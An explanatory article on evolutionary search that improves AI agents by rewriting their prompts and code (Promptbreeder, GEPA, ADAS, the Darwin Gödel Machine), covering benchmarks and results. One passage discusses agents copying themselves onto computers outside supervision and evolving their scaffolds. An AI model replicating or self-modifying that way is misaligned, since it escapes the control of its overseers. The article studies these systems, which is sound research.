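# Evolutionary search over agent prompts and code: Promptbreeder, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine

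## Agents, scaffolds and evolutionary search

Evolutionary search over agent prompts and code improves AI agents by trial and selection. A language model rewrites an agent's prompts or code, each new version is scored on a benchmark, and some of those versions become the parents of the next round. The agent's underlying language model stays the same. The best-known systems, Promptbreeder, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine, appeared between 2023 and 2025. Their vocabulary comes partly from software engineering, for the parts of an agent, and partly from biology, for the search.

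### What an agent consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model is frozen when its weights no longer change after training. A frozen model can still give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks words partly at random, but the probability of each answer stays the same. On its own, a language model cannot open a file or run a program, and it retains nothing from one call to the next.

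The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, makes up for this. It consists of the prompts, tools and program code around the model. Model and scaffold together form an agent, which can carry out a task in several steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. It divides Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An evolutionary search over scaffolds changes Σ but not θ.

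A small coding agent illustrates the division between model and scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts its search from an agent with two tools, a shell that runs commands and an editor that can display or overwrite whole files. The agent's prompt contains the location of a code repository, a description of a problem and instructions for running the tests. Suppose the problem is a date function that fails in leap years. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which requests a search of the repository for the function's name. The scaffold runs the search, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Over the next few calls, the model might ask to display a file, overwrite it with a corrected version and run the tests. The loop ends when the model makes no further requests.

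Everything in this agent apart from the model is ordinary text, and small changes to that text can matter. Rewriting a whole file to fix one line invites mistakes elsewhere in the file, so an editor that replaces only a chosen string may let the same model solve more tasks. The search by Zhang and colleagues found such an editor. Scaffolds can have a large effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Those figures come from a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, but a tenfold gap suggests that a search has considerable room to improve scaffolds.

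### The evolutionary loop

The search repeats a cycle of variation, scoring, selection and inheritance. Suppose the agent above is the only parent. A mutation operator, the procedure that turns a parent into a changed copy, produces one child whose editor can replace single strings and another whose prompt requires a written plan before any edit. The search then runs all three agents on the same 50 programming tasks. Suppose the parent solves 10, the child with the new editor 14 and the child with the plan 9. These counts are their fitness, which a selection rule uses to pick parents for the next round. The child with the new editor has the best chance of being picked. Its children start as copies of it, so they keep the new editor when the next mutation changes something else.

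Evolutionary search borrows several terms from biology with little change in meaning. The population is the set of variants that exist at one time, and a variant's lineage is the chain of parents that led to it. A generation is one round of the cycle. The term is less exact for systems that add one variant at a time, and their designers tend to count iterations instead. Many systems also keep an archive, a stored set of earlier variants from which the search can still draw parents. With an archive, the search can return later to the child that wrote plans and scored 9. Archives are important for open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and useful variants without settling on one best solution.

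Genetic mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, whereas changes to an agent can be based on its past failures. The mutation operator is usually a language model, and its prompt can include the parent's code, earlier scores, or a log of a task on which the parent failed. It is less clear whether the edits respond to those failures. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that the gains designers measure at the end of a run do not show whether any single edit was aimed at the failure that prompted it.

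### What passes from parent to child

Selection can only accumulate changes that pass to offspring. In these systems, offspring inherit text and code, including prompts, tool definitions and the program that controls when to call the model and how to use its output. The search copies these files to the child and then alters them. Every variant uses the same model weights, so the weights don't contribute to the differences between variants. The running record of a task (the search results, displayed files and unfinished reasoning) normally disappears when the task ends, so offspring don't inherit it.

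An agent's descendants also do not inherit the work it produces. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the software under repair from lasting changes to the agent that repairs it. Descendants inherit the string-replacing editor because it is part of the agent, but not the corrected leap-year function, which belongs to the task.

This arrangement has a precedent in John von Neumann's 1940s theory of self-reproducing machines. As Ren and colleagues recount it, the theory separated a mechanism that builds things from a symbolic description that can be copied and varied. In a scaffold search, the files are the description, and the frozen model and the computer do the building. The description may also include the instructions for making the next description, in which case the search is self-referential, because the files being improved also help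 produce the next improvements.

Which part of an agent is heritable matters to the study of uncontrolled AI replication, in which agents copy themselves onto computers outside anyone's supervision. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, but a prompt or script can be changed in a text editor. An agent that reaches its model through a company's online service may also have no access to the weights. If such agents ever evolved, the scaffold therefore seems the likeliest place for early changes. Laboratory experiments that evolve scaffolds are the nearest available evidence on how far such changes can go.

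### From proof to testing

Computer scientists imagined programs that rewrite themselves long before language models existed. The most rigorous design relied on proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine whose initial software contains a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms, formal statements about how the hardware works, what the initial program is, what is known about the environment and what counts as success. Success takes the form of a utility function, for instance the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

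u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the last moment at which the machine runs.

The proof searcher works through pairs of a candidate rewriting program and a proof. It stops when it finds a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

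The design is strong because it compares each rewrite with leaving the software as it is. Unchanged software would keep searching and might find something better later, and the utility of not switching already includes that possibility. A proof that switching is better therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite is worse. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, given consistent axioms and the chosen utility function. The same reasoning rules out a change that would lead the machine to wreck itself later, because that change would lower expected utility today and so could not be proved better. The machine may even alter its utility function, but only if the alteration is an improvement under the old one.

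Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Some of these changes would be real improvements, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A machine with limited time and memory must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Some cases are still easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is clearly worth the short time needed to install the change.

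Zhang and colleagues hold that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that the string-replacing editor would help the coding agent, because a tool's value depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks at hand, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the model in another. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, see the same difficulty in learning systems generally, because their designers know them only through noisy measurements. Finding the premises seems to be a bigger problem than searching for a proof. A proof would need axioms that imply how one particular set of billions of weights responds to a changed tool on unseen tasks, and no one has such axioms. Schmidhuber answered doubts about an uncertain world by correctly pointing out that axioms can be probabilistic, but someone still has to specify the probabilities.

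Testing a rewrite demands much less than proving that it is an improvement. A test runs the old and new versions on a set of tasks and counts the solutions, and it works even when nobody understands why the new version is better. But it doesn't guarantee improvement. The higher count may be luck, or it may hold only for tasks like those in the test, and it doesn't show that the new version will make good rewrites in turn. A search that follows test scores can also get stuck on a design that no small edit improves, which is why Zhang and colleagues added an archive. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that when an agent can keep enlarging the range of programs it might become, a gain on validation tasks is not sufficient evidence of improvement unless that range stays bounded relative to the amount of data. As a compromise between testing and proof, Wu and colleagues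 propose requiring a statistical certificate of improvement for each rewrite, with one allowance for error shared across the whole run. They concede that this is weaker than proof.

Schmidhuber and his collaborators were already testing self-modifications in the 1990s. Their learners modified themselves and then undid any modification that was not followed by faster reward. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the early systems lacked a good source of candidate changes. Ren and colleagues note that these systems had to search through low-level program code or raw network weights, where useful changes are hard to find. They add that language models shrink the search by proposing changes in ordinary language and readable code. Making self-modification practical therefore required dropping the proof requirement, and probably a good mutation operator too.

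### Three systems and their benchmarks

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) applies the evolutionary loop to prompts alone. It evolves both the instructions a model receives before a question and the instructions the model follows to vary them.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) moved the search from prompts to program code. A meta agent programs new agents one after another, drawing on an archive of its earlier designs. The meta agent itself stays fixed.

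In 2025 Zhang and colleagues removed the separate meta agent. Each coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code to produce a child. The system evaluates the child with a benchmark score, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that a change was an improvement.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of grading them. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), contains about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. The researchers built it because the models of the time did well on many tasks but still struggled with multi-step reasoning. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The answer, 72, takes two calculations; other problems take up to eight.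 Grading compares the final number with the stored answer. GSM8K is convenient for a search over prompts because it involves no tools or files.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether an agent can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a resolved issue, usually a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the repair, and its solution is graded with tests it never had access to. Some of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, which checks that the problem is fixed, and others passed all along, which checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three separate reviews of each. They rejected 68.3% of the tasks, mostly for vague descriptions or for tests that would reject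 correct solutions. The reviewers judged that 196 of the final 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes.

The screening did not remove every fault. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and estimates an error rate of 5 to 10%. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each project before a run, since an agent could otherwise look up the human repair. OpenAI warned of a related problem, that models have probably seen these public projects during training. This is perhaps less damaging for an evolutionary search than for a leaderboard. Parent and child usually run on the same frozen model, so whatever the model remembers should raise both scores, although a scaffold that happens to help the model recall more would still look like an improvement.

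Polyglot tests programming in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, using 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to program. It began as the in-house benchmark of Aider, a coding assistant. Most tasks require a solution in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require changes to several files in a large project. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the standard rules allow two attempts and show the test results after the first. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt and showed no test results, so their figures are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

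Scores on both coding benchmarks have risen fast. In August 2024, OpenAI's best result on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o was 33.2%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Liu et al., 2026) reports 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot, both with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The low starting scores in older experiments largely reflect the models available at the time, so the difference between an agent's score and its descendants' scores on the same model is more informative.

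## The language model as mutation operator in Promptbreeder

Genetic programming, in which programs evolve other programs, is decades older than language models. A mutation might swap one operation for another, delete a line or replace part of the program with random code. Most such changes make the program worse. One wrong symbol can stop it from running at all, whereas a slight change to a number inside a neural network usually changes the network's behaviour only slightly. Researchers dealt with this by choosing in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which also limited what could evolve.

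### Learning to mutate from programmers

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) mutated programs with a language model trained on programmers' edits. Programmers save their changes as diffs, which list the lines added and removed, along with a short message about the purpose of each change. The model learned to predict the diff from the original file and the message. During the search, the message serves as an instruction. Given a program and the message "Small change to make_walker function", the model produces an edit that a programmer might have saved under that description.

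A small experiment compares this operator with random mutation. The researchers took a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and introduced up to five bugs, of which four were misnamed variables and the fifth was a division by three. Each operator had to fix every bug in a single mutation. Random mutation's success rate therefore fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random attempts fixed all five. The model, which had only 300 million parameters, could fix all five. Its success rate held steady as misnamed variables were added and dropped only with the wrong divisor, a different kind of mistake.

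This function is a textbook exercise, so the model's training data probably included correct versions of it. The main experiment avoids that problem by evolving Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator the training data did not cover. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs from one mediocre hand-written robot. Lehman and colleagues also found that special training on diffs was unnecessary. General code models from OpenAI, given only a suitable prompt or an instruction to edit, repaired the buggy function more reliably than the diff model did. Promptbreeder and its successors use general-purpose models in this way.

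*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that used a frozen model to find new mathematics. It searched for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, in a many-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. A fixed algorithm builds the set one point at a time, and FunSearch evolves only the short function that decides which point to try next. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of this function in order of score, followed by the header of a third version for the model to complete. A separate program then runs and scores the new version. With on the order of a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

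The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a test of whether FunSearch needed its language model, using a related problem where the aim was to find a set of 3,003 vectors. The researchers kept the rest of FunSearch but replaced the model with random mutations that inserted, deleted and altered operations in the code. They had tuned these mutations so that they could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. The random version stopped at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs. With the language model, two of five runs found the complete set after roughly two million programs. No run found it when the researchers kept the model but sampled programs repeatedly from the original prompt, without feeding good ones back. Random mutation did better than the researchers had expected, which they attributed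 to the other parts of the system.

### One prompt through Promptbreeder

Fernando and colleagues applied the same kind of operator to prompts. Promptbreeder's unit of evolution consists of two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. The model first receives a question with one task-prompt and writes out its working, then receives that working with the other task-prompt and gives a final answer. In a version with worked examples, the unit also includes a few solutions that led to correct answers, and these go before each new question.

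The basic mutation is a single call to the model:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

Here P is the parent task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, and the plus sign joins the two texts. The model writes a continuation, P′, which becomes the new task-prompt. The mutation-prompts also evolve, through a similar call.

For the math problems of GSM8K, a run starts from the sentence "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". To make 50 different units from it, Promptbreeder joins the sentence to a mutation-prompt from a starting list of 56 and a "thinking style" from a list of 39, and lets the model continue the text. Thinking styles are general advice, such as working step by step or questioning the assumptions behind a problem. One resulting prompt was an instruction to break the problem into smaller, more manageable parts, worded almost like one of the thinking styles. Another was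 an instruction to draw a diagram.

In one round of evolution, Promptbreeder might compare the prompt about smaller parts with a randomly chosen rival. It measures a prompt's fitness by drawing 100 questions from the training set and counting the correct answers. If the prompt about smaller parts gets 70 right and the rival gets 62, Promptbreeder keeps the winner and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. This contest is called a binary tournament. If the winner's mutation-prompt is to explain the instruction as a good teacher would to a child, the model might write, "Read the story slowly, do one small sum at a time, and write down the last number." The new prompt then competes in later rounds. In each generation the 50 units form 25 random pairs, and a run typically lasted 20 to 30 generations.

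Rewriting the parent in this way is one of nine operators, and Promptbreeder picks among them with equal probability. A second direct operator ignores the parent and combines the original problem description with the phrase "A list of 100 hints". It keeps the first hint the model writes, which lets the search return to the task if its prompts have drifted far from it.

Other operators draw on the whole population. The model receives a numbered list of current task-prompts, with near-duplicates removed, and adds a new one. The list omits fitness scores because in early trials the model did not use them sensibly and copied existing entries. In one variant, the list runs from worst to best but is labeled as running from best to worst. The model tended to imitate whatever came last, and the false label seemed to make its output more varied.

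The lineage-based operator uses a list, stored with each unit, of its ancestors that were the best in the population at the time. The model receives them in chronological order, labelled in a heading as increasing in quality, and adds the next one. If the prompt about smaller parts had once been the best in the population, it would be on this list for its descendants.

Another operator is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The model receives a worked solution that led to a correct answer and tries to infer the instruction behind it. In one example, the solutions mixed a four-step checklist (read carefully, understand, choose, double-check) with an irrelevant line about the arguments for and against a statement. The resulting prompt kept the checklist and dropped the irrelevant line. Finally, after any mutation, crossover has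 a 10% chance of replacing the new task-prompt with one from another unit, more often a fit one.

Most mutations did not improve the score. On GSM8K, the lineage-based operator produced a child that scored higher than its parent in 26% of cases, compared with 12% for direct mutation, 10.7% for the plain population list, 12.7% for the ranked list and 6.3% for the Lamarckian operator. Some of these successes must be luck, because a score on 100 random questions can easily vary by several points. But the lineage-based operator's higher success rate suggests that a model can extend a trend when its prompt contains a series of successes.

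### Results with PaLM 2-L

The experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. With the best evolved prompts and no worked examples, the model answered 83.9% of GSM8K's test questions correctly. It reached 80.2% with OPRO, a prompt optimizer that uses one fixed mutation prompt, and 60.5% with an elaborate hand-written prompt that told it to plan before solving. Evolving worked examples along with the prompts did not help on this benchmark (83.5%). The gains were larger on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where Promptbreeder scored 62.2% and the best competing prompt on the same model scored 45.7%.

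Fernando and colleagues also tested Promptbreeder on a task that calls for longer instructions, recognising hate speech in the ETHOS dataset. A pair of evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". That prompt is a weak baseline, because the evolved prompts contain definitions and a list of criteria that a person could also have written in an hour.

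The comparison with OPRO is fairer, and Promptbreeder's lead there is 3.7 points. It is hard to tell what the search learned, because the winning GSM8K prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". PaLM 2-L had no special training to follow instructions, and models of that kind are sensitive to phrasing, so a search over phrasings had many improvements to find. Current models answer nearly all GSM8K questions without any special prompt, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, while the algorithm remains more relevant.

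### GEPA and the use of failures

Promptbreeder's operators show the model other prompts and successful solutions, but never a question that the parent prompt got wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) includes the parent's failures in the mutation prompt. It works on systems with one or more prompts, such as a question-answering program that uses one prompt for the search queries and another for the final answer.

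GEPA first runs a chosen parent on a small batch of training tasks and records the inputs, the model's reasoning and the output of any tools. The evaluator returns a score and any text feedback it can supply, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements. GEPA then gives the model this record and one of the parent's prompts, and asks it to identify which parts of the prompt led to the successes and failures and to write a revision. It runs the revised system on the same batch and discards the revision unless the score rises. It scores the remaining revisions on a separate validation set. Any candidate with the best score on at least one validation task can become a parent, unless another candidate makes it redundant, and candidates that lead on more tasks are more likely to be picked.

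This process produces detailed prompts. One began as only an instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the documents found so far. After evolution, it included an explanation that the second search should look for documents the first had missed, along with examples. In one example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

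Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with two models and counted the rollouts each method used, where one rollout is one scored attempt at a task. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 after about 3,900 rollouts per benchmark. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 rollouts, and the earlier prompt optimizer MIPROv2 reached 47.8. The largest difference was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. GEPA raised the score there from 42.3 to 62.3, and GRPO only to 43.3. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and between 79 and 737 of them on the tasks it learned from.

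GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 38 against 32. Plausibly, explaining what a task requires in the prompt helps with search queries but does little for a small model that is weak at competition mathematics.

GEPA's success depended on how it chose which prompts to mutate, as well as on reading failures. On four of the benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues kept the mutation operator but always mutated the candidate with the highest average. The gain fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, so about half of it depended on the choice of prompts.

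The operator will also produce harmful prompts if the score rewards them. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The evolved prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the answer placeholder instead of a number.

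### In what sense the mutations are directed

Calling such mutations directed could mean simply that they favour certain kinds of change, which the comparisons with random mutation establish. A language model concentrates its attempts on the tiny fraction of possible edits that produce code that runs or sentences that make sense. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes FunSearch's method as a form of enumerative search, which generates candidates and then tests them. It points out that the model's training data apparently had nothing specifically to do with the cap set problem, a reason to doubt the tempting view that the model understood something about cap sets. A general sense of what good code looks like would be enough to explain FunSearch's advantage over random mutation.

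The same preference can limit how widely a search explores. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They had a language model mutate a small program, then mutate each result in turn for 300 steps, and accepted every valid program. They counted the different structures each chain visited, treating two programs as the same structure if they differed only in details such as left and right. Random mutation visited about 143 structures per chain, while the language model visited a median of about 10 across 50 wordings of the mutation prompt. Most of the language model's chains soon cycled among a few programs, and some alternated between two.

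The number of structures depended heavily on the prompt's wording, averaging 140 when the instruction was to include "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it was to apply "a small mutation". It also varied by model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes stayed within a single one for the whole chain. These figures may not carry over to ordinary code, because the programs were written in a toy language with 17 basic elements and Gurkan and colleagues did not check whether structurally identical programs behaved differently. But Fernando and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in prompts. When they fed a model's output straight back to it, the text either degenerated or got stuck. To counter this, they added random characters to the mutation prompts, made the sampling more random, and lowered the fitness of prompts that resembled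 others.

"Directed" can also mean that an edit responds to the failure that prompted it. GEPA at least supplies the information needed for this, and its advice about wider regions reads like such a response. But selection would raise the final score even if the edits ignored the failures, so the individual edits are better evidence than the score.

### What changed in 121 recorded runs

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded every program, prompt and score in 121 evolutionary runs of 100 iterations each. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 different programs and covers four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks. Six of the tasks are mathematical constructions, such as packing circles into a space, and ten come from programming contests. The evolved programs were solutions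 to these problems, not agents, so the findings describe how language models mutate code in general and are only indirect evidence about scaffolds.

The frameworks differ in how much direction they give the model. GEPA, here applied to code, again showed the model its failures, yet it kept about four in five of the resulting programs (1,708 of 2,137) out of the population.

The researchers developed nine types of edit by reading samples, and a language model then labelled all the edits. For three types they give an odds ratio, which is the odds that an edit with that label raised the score, divided by the odds for other edits. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

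| Edit type | What the edit does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library | 3.58 |
| Efficiency | Gets the same result with less computation | 1.61 |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach | 1.55 |
| Composition | Adds a new component beside the existing ones | lower |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role | lower |
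| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numerical constants or settings | lower |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect | lower |
| Pruning | Removes a component | lower |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour | lower |

The ratio of 3.58 needs caution because it rests on 104 edits and depends on the external dependency label. When the researchers checked 200 edits by hand, the model and a human reader agreed well on every label except that one. About two thirds of the edits also had more than one label. In one case the search added an optimization library and rewrote the algorithm around it, and the gain from such an edit can't be credited to the library alone.

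Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the searches spent most of their effort on types of edit that seldom help. Their figures weaken this conclusion slightly, because tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new record as among all edits. It often improved a good program slightly, though it rarely produced a breakthrough. The amount of tuning also depended strongly on the edit format. On one contest problem, tuning made up 20% of the changed lines when a DeepSeek model wrote its edits as diffs, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

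About 30% of the lines added in a typical run repeated lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five iterations before. In one run, the constant 0.99992, which sets how fast an optimization procedure cools, was deleted and restored twice. The share of repeats rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, and the pattern appeared in all four frameworks, including GEPA. Some of this repetition is harmless. Restoring a line can be the right response to a bad edit, and the 30% also includes changes to comments and spacing, as well as lines that differ from a deleted one only in their numbers. But the prompts seldom include what the lineage has already tried, and the operator would presumably repeat itself less if they did.

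To test whether 36 of the breakthroughs were repeatable, the researchers gave a model the same prompt ten more times for each. Nearly all the new programs ran, but almost none matched the original. Their median score was 0.76 of the original's, from which Pelleriti and colleagues infer that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. That seems too generous, because 0.76 is a fraction of the whole score, not of the improvement over the parent, and a parent often scores nearly as well as the child that beats it. If the parent scored 0.9 of the new record, a replay at 0.76 is worse than the parent. In one problem the replays reached 0.96 of the record, and the researchers classify that case as a return to the parent. The prompt makes a competent program likely, but the record seems to depend a good deal on a lucky sample that selection then preserved.

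The lineage of the final winner contained a median of only six steps in the mathematical tasks and four in the contest problems, out of 100 iterations. The researchers also scored 30 results from the contest problems on hidden tests that the search could not use. In 9 cases, the hidden score had fallen while the public score rose. In one of these cases, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

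The last experiment asks how much of a run's progress came from new program structure and how much from better constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of a run, kept its structure s₀ fixed and tuned its constants with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting. They define the tuning gap as

Δ(s₀) = f\*(evo) − f\*(BO, s₀)

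where f\*(evo) is the best score of the whole evolutionary run and f\*(BO, s₀) is the best score that tuning alone achieves. A gap near zero or below it means that the later iterations found nothing that tuning could not have supplied.

Each program got 24 trials, with a median of six constants to adjust. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers could compare the result with the run's final score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. The most extreme case was a problem about spreading points so that no three form a small triangle. Evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while an intermediate program scored 0.886 after tuning. Evolution had still found the program structure that the tuner started from, but on these mathematical tasks a language model was an inefficient way to adjust numbers. Agent scaffolds consist mostly of instructions and control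 logic and have fewer constants to tune, so a numerical optimizer could probably replace less of the search there.

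## Searching over agent code in ADAS

Promptbreeder can rewrite every word of its prompts, but it always calls the model twice per question, in the same order, because the program that makes those calls does not evolve. In ADAS, Hu and colleagues evolve the program itself. Each agent is a piece of Python code that contains the prompts and determines how often to call the model, which tools to run and what to do with each result.

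### What code can express

One agent found by the ADAS search answers graduate-level science questions. Its first model call splits the question into smaller problems. A loop then sends each problem to a separate call, in which the model plays a physics, chemistry, biology or general expert. A last call combines the partial answers. A search over prompts for a fixed sequence of calls could not produce this agent, because the number of calls depends on how many problems the first call lists. One obvious flaw is that the code assigns problems to experts in rotation, so a problem about chemical bonds goes to the physics expert if it comes first on the list.

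Some earlier systems represented agents as graphs or networks, with model calls as nodes, and searched by adjusting the connections. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that graphs need complicated extensions to express conditions and parallel steps, and that networks give little exact control over execution. Ordinary code already has loops and conditions. Hu and colleagues add that Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, so the space of Python programs contains every possible agent. This guarantee is weak because the space also contains every useless program. They argue more persuasively that language models have been trained on a lot of code and that a search over code can reuse existing software.

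Code also has a disadvantage, because a search over it has to rely on a language model's guesses. The blog post *review automated design of agentic systems* notes that a search over numerical connection weights can instead estimate which small adjustments would raise the score.

### The three parts of a search

*Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) states the general problem as follows:

maximise J(M, H) over H, where J(M, H) = E[ r(τ, x) ]

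M is the frozen model and H is the scaffold. The task x comes from a distribution of tasks, τ is the complete record of the agent's attempt at x, and r is that attempt's score. The expectation E averages over the tasks and the randomness in the model's output.

Hu and colleagues divide any method for solving this problem into three parts. The search space is the set of agents the method can represent. The search algorithm determines how the method explores that space, and must balance trying new designs against refining good ones. The evaluation function measures each candidate. It could account for cost, speed or safety, but in their experiments it measures only task performance. It can only estimate J because it uses a limited sample of tasks.

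### Meta Agent Search

"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" uses ADAS as the name for a whole research area and tests an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. The algorithm relies on a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine work such as formatting prompts and sending them to the model. An agent is then a single function called "forward", which receives a task and returns an answer. In one hand-written example, the function asks the model for a solution and then calls the model again as a critic. Until the critic accepts the answer, the function passes the criticism back and asks for another attempt, up to five times.

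The archive normally starts with five or seven hand-designed agents. In each iteration, the meta agent receives a long prompt with instructions to design an "interestingly new" agent. The prompt includes the framework, the code and scores of every agent in the archive, and examples of common coding mistakes. The meta agent replies with its reasoning, a name for the design and the code of the forward function.

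The meta agent then reflects on its proposal in two rounds. In the first, it compares the proposal with the archive, replaces it if it is not new enough, and looks for errors and possible improvements. In the second, it checks the code against the list of common mistakes again. The framework then runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times. The framework then adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is poor, and starts the next iteration.

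ADAS's search is a loose form of evolution. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that Hu and colleagues compare the recombination of archived designs to crossover but define no explicit population or selection operator. No agent has a definite parent, because the meta agent reads the whole archive before writing a new function. The meta agent makes a selection when it decides which designs to borrow from, and the researchers make another at the end when they pick the best agent. Good discoveries improve the archive that the meta agent reads but do not change how the meta agent works.

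The archive also contains each agent's overall score but no log of how the agent failed, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a later system that stores the code, scores and execution traces of all earlier candidates as files. Its coding agent can open any of these files before it writes the next scaffold. Like ADAS, the system has no rule for choosing parents.

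### How the best ARC agent emerged

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Hu and colleagues had agents write a program for the rule, and gave them a tool that runs the program on the examples. They used only easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five. The validation set had 20 puzzles and the test set 60, and each agent attempted every puzzle five times. The meta agent used GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and ran for 25 iterations. The agents it designed used the cheaper GPT-3.5.

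In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that produced several solutions, refined them and combined the best, and later designs tended to reuse this pattern. Iteration 5 introduced feedback from diverse sources. Iteration 11 added experts who judged qualities such as efficiency and simplicity, and iteration 12 added feedback in the style of a human reviewer. These three ideas did not produce high scores immediately, but the best agent of the run combined all three. It writes five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. A simulated human reviewer and experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity then comment on each program. The agent revises each one three times and passes the best three to a final call, which writes the answer.

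This agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles (± 3.9, a 95% confidence interval). The best hand-designed agent, which combines several independent answers, solved 8.0% (± 3.2). The test had 60 puzzles, so the first agent solved about eight and the second about five, and the confidence intervals overlap.

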